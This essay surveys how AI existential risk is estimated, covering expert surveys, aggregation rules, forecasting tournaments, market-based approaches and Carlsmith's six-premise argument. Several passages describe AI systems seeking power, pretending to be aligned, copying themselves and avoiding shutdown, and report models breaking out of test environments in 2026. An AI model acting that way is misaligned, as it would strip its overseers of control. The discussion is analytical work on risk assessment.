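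In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gathering resources and avoiding correction help with almost any goal. The experts who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned. Understanding the arguments may make people worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about them. Because the survey was taken at a single moment, it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

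People who have chosen to work on the problem give much higher numbers. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organizers asked attendees, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. They have thought about the question far more than the average conference author. But they probably would have chosen other careers if they had thought the risk was 1%, so their answers aren't an independent check on the risk.

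*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even higher estimates from an audience at Harvard University, who answered a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was between 40% and 60%. The study offers several reasons for the gap between this and the researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk. They picked from ranges instead of entering a number, the question now included the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, and AI had advanced a lot in the more than two years between the surveys. The first reason is probably the most important. The result is therefore very weak evidence of what the public thinks, but it illustrates how far self-selection can move an average.

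Some surveys report alarming probabilities because they set a low threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which the same experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They judged that, if things went on as usual, 18 of these risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Five still did even with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and inequality and unemployment. But the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. These figures are about events that humanity would survive, so they aren't comparable to a p(doom).

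Other surveys don't ask for a probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents expected systems resembling AGI within a few years, and that a sizable minority feared AI would escape human control. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. This result shows policy preferences rather than probability estimates. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% might want a pause because the stakes are so high, and someone at 20% might oppose one because they expect it to fail. As with the other surveys, how well the result represents the field depends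 on who was invited and how many replied.

### Turning many answers into one

In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the undated question about AI advances was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Both correctly summarize the same 1,321 answers, though the mean is more than three times the median. Such gaps can arise when a few answers are very high. If five researchers give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the median is 5%, but the 90% answer raises the mean to about 23%.

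The mean is their sum divided by five, 116.1% / 5, or about 23%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts the probabilities to odds of 1:999, 1:99, 1:19, 1:4 and 9:1, or roughly 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9 as decimals. The fifth root of their product is about 0.065. Dividing this by one plus itself converts it back to a probability, 0.065 / 1.065, or about 6%.

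The rules respond very differently to a change in one person's answer:

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises from 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.2% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 1.6% | 9.6% |

The mean is the right rule if exactly one of the five researchers has the correct view of the world and we have no idea which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the sum of one-fifth of each answer. Another advantage is that if everyone divides 100% among five outcomes, the five means also add up to 100%, whereas AI Impacts' medians added up to 80%. But when most answers are low, a single high answer can largely determine the mean. The researcher at 90% supplies 18 of the 23 percentage points, and even if the other four all said 0%, the mean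 would still be 18%. A researcher with excellent reasons to put the risk at one in a million rather than one in a thousand would barely change the result.

Using the median requires only the assumption that the middle answer is a sensible summary of the group. It protects against jokes, typing errors and people who didn't read the question, which matters in a 15-minute survey, because it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. But this also means it can miss real changes in opinion. If the researchers at 20% and 90% both lowered their answers to 6%, most people would say that the group had become much less worried, but the median would stay at 5%.

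Using the geometric mean of odds assumes that each answer reflects the evidence with some error, and that errors are about as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it. Going from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as about the same change as going from 20% to 71%, since each multiplies the odds by about ten. Using odds also ensures that the combined probabilities of doom and no doom add up to 100%. The geometric means of the five probabilities themselves are 3.9% for doom and 59.6% for no doom, which add up to only 63.5%.

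Another argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose everyone learns something that doubles the odds of doom. The combined estimate rises from 6.1% to 11.6% whether the five researchers revise their answers before we combine them or we combine the answers first and revise the result. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, revising first gives 28% and combining first gives 38%, an awkward difference given that the answers and the evidence are the same.

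The geometric mean of odds has its own problem with AI Impacts' data. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, and the method multiplies everyone's odds together, so one such answer makes the combined probability 0% however worried everyone else is. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave 0% to an extremely bad outcome. Most of them probably meant "very small", and an analyst could replace their zeros with a small number. But when a quarter of the answers are zeros, replacing them with 0.1% gives combined odds more than five times as high as replacing them with 0.0001%, and the survey doesn't show which is closer to what people meant.

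The best way to combine the answers depends on the purpose. For describing what AI researchers think, the median is a reasonable start if it is reported with the share of people above 10% and the share at 0%. For deciding how seriously to take the risk, the choice depends on why people disagree. There is a better case for the geometric mean of odds if they have seen different evidence and each made some errors in weighing it, and for the mean if they have incompatible pictures of what AI is. Field's two groups, one of which sees AI as a tool and the other as an agent, look more like the second case, which is some reason to take the mean of 16% as seriously as the median of 5%. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report by Tom Adamczewski with open-source code for analyzing the survey, so readers can try other approaches on the real answers.

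All three rules also weight respondents equally, as if each had reached a view separately. Researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so a survey of 2,778 people contains far fewer than 2,778 independent opinions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme example. It put AI Impacts' undated question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. This agreement adds little to what the researchers had already said, although it would be impressive among 241 people who had examined the evidence separately. Developers train these models on much of the same text, which very likely includes news reports of the surveys themselves.

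## Forecasting tournaments and structured argument between experts

People who answer a survey usually spend a few minutes on extinction, hear no counterarguments and gain nothing by being right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute instead paid experts and superforecasters to argue about threats to humanity for four months, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate hardly narrowed this roughly eightfold gap.

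### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In its recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team promised questions about AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over three periods: under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. The organizers wanted the short-run questions so they could check later whether the most accurate people held distinctive views about the long run.

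The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally discussed them again after reading another team's reasoning. Each team wrote up the main arguments on each side. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations only if they also forecast well.

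In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the tournament's lead author explains that catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The extinction threshold probably lowered the estimates, since several teams argued that an AI system would struggle to find every remote community and would have little reason to look. An AI takeover that killed less than 10% of the population would count as neither.

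### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance. If she reports 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. If she reports 0% or 20% instead, it rises to 0.10. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

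The Brier score stops being proper when the event is extinction. Anyone who lives to receive a score lives in a world where extinction didn't happen, so the only penalty she can ever pay is the square of her own number. Her best answer is 0%, whatever she believes. (A prize due in 2100 wouldn't motivate many people anyway.)

The tournament therefore used a substitute scoring method for questions about the years after 2030. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. They illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can guess zero, search online briefly and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. They win a prize only if all three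 agree. All three could agree on zero, and then nobody would gain by working harder. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and expect serious work to lead to the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

Private information is also a problem for the method. A forecaster who finds an obscure article has a reason to ignore it if she thinks the other team won't have seen it. Karger and his coauthors therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

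In a randomized experiment on questions with checkable answers, people under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people under an ordinary proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weaker evidence that it makes forecasts of extinction accurate, because it cannot penalize a mistake that everyone shares. For example, a forecaster who privately believes the risk is 30% but knows that the others will say 1% scores best by predicting 1%.

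In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that those who predicted others best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is a weak reason to trust the lower numbers. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may just know each other's opinions.

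### Why four months of argument changed so little

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about every kind of threat, most of all AI. Across all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster.

One possible explanation is that superforecasters didn't expect powerful AI to arrive in time to do much harm. A survey after the tournament tested this by asking people to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The medians come from the participants who replied, 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts, so they differ a little from the main results:

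| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | about 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | about 2 |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples if AGI is assumed, but most of the gap between them and the experts remains. Extending the forecast by a century narrows the gap more. These ratios are rough because the wording of the questions varied slightly and the expert sample is small. Still, the two groups seem to have disagreed less about whether AI could eventually destroy humanity than about whether it could do so quickly.

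Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a psychological reason why the disagreement persisted. Weighing the evidence impartially should have brought participants closer together, but they may have looked for support for what they already thought, especially since their long-run forecasts could not be checked for decades. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

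Some of the reasons may be more mundane. Participants who commented on the announcement said feedback in comment threads could take more than a week, and one had wanted to discuss the disagreements on calls. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe, though it is not far from the 5% in the much larger surveys of AI researchers.

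### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost exactly as accurate as each other, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. But the typical individual failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

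Both groups badly underestimated AI. The institute looked up how much probability each had given to the results that actually occurred on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
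| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This counts in their favor, but less than being more accurate on all four questions suggests, because the questions measure much the same thing. The experts also expected faster progress in green technology, but were less accurate there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and the AI experts were more accurate because their field did move fast.

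More recent forecasts of AI show the same ordering. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

The tournament data don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk.

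In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters estimated that the arrival of AGI by 2070 would raise the risk of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%. They were wrong about the speed of AI progress, so someone who trusted them in 2022 should probably have moved a good part of the way from 0.2% to 1% by now. Moving from 1% to the experts' 6% would require evidence that powerful AI, once it exists, is likely to kill everyone, and scores on mathematics tests provide very little evidence of that.

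### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject, AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, describes eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls between 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

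Participants estimated the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the drop was not necessarily a response to the skeptics' arguments.

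Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the problem. The institute therefore asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. Suppose a concerned participant estimates the risk at 25% and thinks that some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Either answer would change her estimate, but the average weighted by probability is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, which is still 25%. At least half the participants in each group had a question about as informative as this one. By the institute's measure, such a question provides only 5% to 10% of the information they would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens.

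The question expected to narrow the gap between the two groups most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, while the absence of one would reassure the concerned group. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The expected change was small partly because the two groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the skeptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects, which take up much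 of the public debate, would have changed neither group's views much.

Models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, which looks like the kind of demonstration the skeptics had in mind. It is less clear whether this meets the terms of the METR question, since a model that can escape a test may not be able to keep running despite attempts to shut it down.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy. Some of this agreement comes from the broader list of outcomes. But the skeptics also gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. They disagreed about how soon afterwards AI would displace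 humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

Skeptics need a good argument for expecting a delay of several centuries between building such AI and humans being displaced by it, and the institute lists their reasons as a question for further research. They tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Both starting points are plausible, and events before 2030 are unlikely to settle which fits AI better. One skeptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so the two groups may disagree less about what to do than about the probability.

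### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it plans to continue through 2028. More than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer questions about AI and explain their reasoning. Many of the questions will have answers within a few years, so the institute can score the forecasts as the answers come in.

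In May and June 2026 the panel's experts gave an overall probability of an AI-caused catastrophe as well as their estimates for slow and rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) sets the experts' overall figures beside the median forecast of four leading AI models:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
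| Panel experts, May and June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, so the second row deserves some attention. However, among the tournament's human forecasters, skill on questions that resolve soon was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI models to differ. The four models' own answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

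Superforecasters are no longer consistently less worried about AI than experts. In the same Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The two groups' views on the pace of AI have also converged. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Over nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as experts had.

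Experts and superforecasters may still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. In April and May 2026, both groups predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

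The institute misreported one of the panel's early results. It announced that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. But the experts had predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. A predicted vote share is different from a probability, since a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

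For example, suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of a world so transformed that 90% of panelists choose "rapid", and a 90% chance of a more ambiguous world in which 15% do. The expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, so the expert would answer "23%" while giving only a 10% chance that most of the panel calls progress rapid. Readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected its wording. The error doesn't affect the risk estimates, which came from separate questions, but the 23% and 28% are not valid weights for combining the risk under rapid progress with the risk under slow progress.

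### Why a prediction market can't price extinction

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract trades at 30 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as roughly 30% likely, because anyone who thought it much more likely could expect to profit by buying. But a contract on human extinction would pay only when nobody is left to collect. It is worthless even to a buyer who puts the risk at 90%, so a price near zero wouldn't indicate what traders believe about the risk.

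Two people can get around this by having the skeptic pay in advance. Suppose a worried person thinks there is a 20% chance of extinction within ten years. Ignoring interest, she could accept $100 from a skeptic now and promise to repay up to $125 if they are both alive in ten years, since 0.8 × $125 is $100. The skeptic expects an almost certain profit. But he has to trust her to keep $125 available, even though she took the deal because she thought the money might be worth more to her now.

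This bet is a loan, and the extra $25 is interest. So if enough people with money expected the world to end, interest rates across the whole economy should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, make this argument and add that the opposite expectation would have the same effect. People who expect AI to make them much richer also have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer a higher rate to persuade them to lend. In the simplest version of the standard model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

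r = ρ + θg + δ

where ρ stands for impatience, g for the growth of consumption, θ for how fast extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ for the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 10%, the rate would rise to 11%.

In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or financial markets were badly wrong. Low rates are some evidence that investors were not expecting an AI boom, but much weaker evidence against a p(doom) as high as many researchers give. A 10% risk of extinction over a decade is about 1.05% a year, so even if every investor believed it, the formula would add only about one percentage point to the rate. Inflation, government borrowing and central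 banks can all produce changes of that size.

Economists also dispute the link between AI and interest rates. "Will transformative AI raise interest rates?" (2025), a post on the economics blog *Marginal Revolution*, argues that growth can take different forms, and that someone who expects AI to produce new medicines may want to save up for them. The blog's "AGI Could Lower Interest Rates" (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percentage points to more than 20. If this model is roughly right, bond yields could be low even when investors fully expect transformative AI.

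Another approach is to watch how bond yields move when companies release new AI models. *Marginal Revolution*'s "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" (2025) quotes a study of releases in 2023 and 2024 in which long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means investors came to expect less growth, less danger, or both. The releases could also have made investors less certain about the future, which gives people a reason to save and so pushes yields down. A rise in yields alone would not have shown whether investors had become more hopeful about AI or more afraid of it.

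## Multiplying the steps that lead to catastrophe

Surveys mostly produce a single overall probability, which doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Another approach is to list the steps that would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. Someone who disagrees with the result can then find the step they disagree about. The best-known estimate of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He multiplied six probabilities and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

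### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people.

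| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
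| High-impact failure | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based his feasibility estimate on his own forecast of AI progress and his colleagues' research, and invited readers to substitute their own number. He thought the incentives would probably be strong because many useful tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the world. His main reason for doubt was that collections of specialized systems might do the same work.

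He was least sure how hard alignment would be. Training may give a system goals that nobody intended, and the system might pretend to be better behaved than it is. But training hard against any visible attempt to gain power might help a lot, and ordinary testing should catch many problems before release.

He gave high-impact failure 65% because he expected less careful companies and governments to use unsafe systems if they were tempting, and others to feel pressure to follow. But smaller accidents might provide enough warning, and everyone has a strong reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. Disempowerment gets a lower number because a trillion dollars in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is a long way from the end of human control. He gave the last premise 95%, though he admitted he hadn't thought about it very much. It could be false if the AI systems that took over went on to create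 a good future.

Carlsmith said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for cases that don't quite fit the premises. He also said his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### How sensitive the total is

The total is a product, so it changes in proportion to each premise's probability. Doubling the probability of alignment difficulty, for example, doubles the total. Some premises can raise the total much more than others. Raising feasibility from 65% to the maximum of 100% multiplies the total by about 1.5, while raising disempowerment from 40% to 100% multiplies it by 2.5. If any of the six premises has a probability of zero, the total is also zero.

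| Change to Carlsmith's numbers | New total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Catastrophe falls from 95% to 50% | 2.7% |
| Alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Alignment difficulty rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Feasibility rises from 65% to 100% | 7.9% |
| Feasibility and incentives both rise to 100% | 9.9% |
| The first five premises each rise by 10 points | 12.0% |
| The first five premises each fall by 10 points | 1.8% |
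| The first five premises each rise by 20 points | 24.7% |
| The first five premises each fall by 20 points | 0.5% |

Few people could say with confidence whether one of these probabilities should be 40% or 60%, but an error of 20 points in the same direction on five premises would move the final estimate from 5% to either 25% or 0.5%. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

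In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no reason and no new numbers for the premises. One possible reason appears in his exchange with Nate Soares, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith wrote there that he was thinking of revising the disempowerment premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humans lose all power might overlap more than he had assumed. To reach 10% by that change alone, he would have had to raise the premise's probability from 40% to about 78%, so he probably changed his mind about something else as well.

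The first two premises look much more likely now than they did in 2021. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that in April 2026 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the arrival of transformative AI in 2032. They define this as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, a stricter test than Carlsmith's. Companies also now compete to sell AI agents that plan and act. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged raises Carlsmith's estimate to 9.9%. But the other four may also need revising, because if AI arrives decades earlier than Carlsmith expected, people have had less time to work on alignment.

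### What the reviewers gave

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers made theirs public with at least some numbers. Ten of them estimated at least the first five premises separately:

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
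| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
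| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The other two were Soares, who gave more than 77%, and an anonymous computer scientist, who gave less than 0.001%. The median of all twelve is about 3%, but it is a poor summary of a group whose highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of nearly 4 million.

The estimates for each step are more useful than the totals. Wallace and the software engineer both arrived at 2%, but for almost opposite reasons. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely to exist by 2070 but would probably do great damage if people built and used unsafe ones. The engineer expected APS systems to arrive but thought warnings and corrections would prevent a disaster. If APS systems arrived tomorrow, Wallace's numbers would imply a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's only 2.5%.

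Thorstad's very low total comes mainly from two premises. He doubted that a wide range of goals would lead AI systems to seek power, and that humans could lose power permanently. If we replace his 0.1% and 0.5% with Carlsmith's 40% for each and keep his other four numbers, his total rises to 0.7%, more than 30,000 times his original figure.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, whose medians by May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three, and their numbers imply a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, not far below his 13.5%. Given such a failure, however, Carlsmith's last two premises imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe, while theirs imply 2%. Part of that gap is about values, since forecasting alone can't settle whether it would be a catastrophe for AI systems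 to replace humans in power. Carlsmith said he moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him.

### Why each number depends on the steps before it

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is therefore the chance that AI systems disempower humanity in a world where people have already built APS systems, found them hard to align, used them anyway and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. It is hard to imagine living in that world and estimate the chance from there, and people who don't try tend to give the number that seems right today.

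Suppose we think our world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 30% chance in a careful one. Any one step, considered alone, therefore has a 60% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 0.6^6, or 4.7%. But the true probability of all six happening is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.3^6, which is 26.6%.

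The difference arises because each step that happens is evidence about which world we are in. After the first step, the chance that we are in the careless world rises from 50% to 75%, so the second step has a 75% chance of happening, not 60%. Given that the earlier steps have happened, the probabilities of the six steps are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 26.6%. Using 60% for every step, though correct for each step on its own, would understate the total by a factor of more than five.

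Carlsmith's estimate for alignment difficulty also changed slightly depending on whether he assumed strong incentives to build APS systems. He put it at 40% with that assumption and 35% in a shorter version of the argument without it. He thought an unsafe system was less likely to look attractive enough to use without strong incentives.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the overall probability of catastrophe. Wallace suspected that nobody will build APS systems without first understanding how AI systems come to have goals. If he is right, learning that APS systems exist should make alignment look easier, and someone who forgot to condition on feasibility would overestimate the risk.

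The steps can be connected in this way without causing one another. Carlsmith pointed out that how hard alignment is and how well governments respond seem to be quite separate facts about the world. They are connected mostly by our uncertainty about whose general picture of AI is correct. If Eliezer Yudkowsky turned out to be right about the early steps, we should trust him more on the later ones. The same issue comes up when people instead multiply the chances that each protection fails, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do in *AI Survival Stories*. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no idea how well the protections work should give a higher probability of doom than their model initially implies, because of how the protections relate to one another.

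### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which an estimator makes almost anything look unlikely by listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each. Trump won the nomination, and in hindsight, a candidate who clears the first two or three hurdles probably has some strength that will help with the rest.

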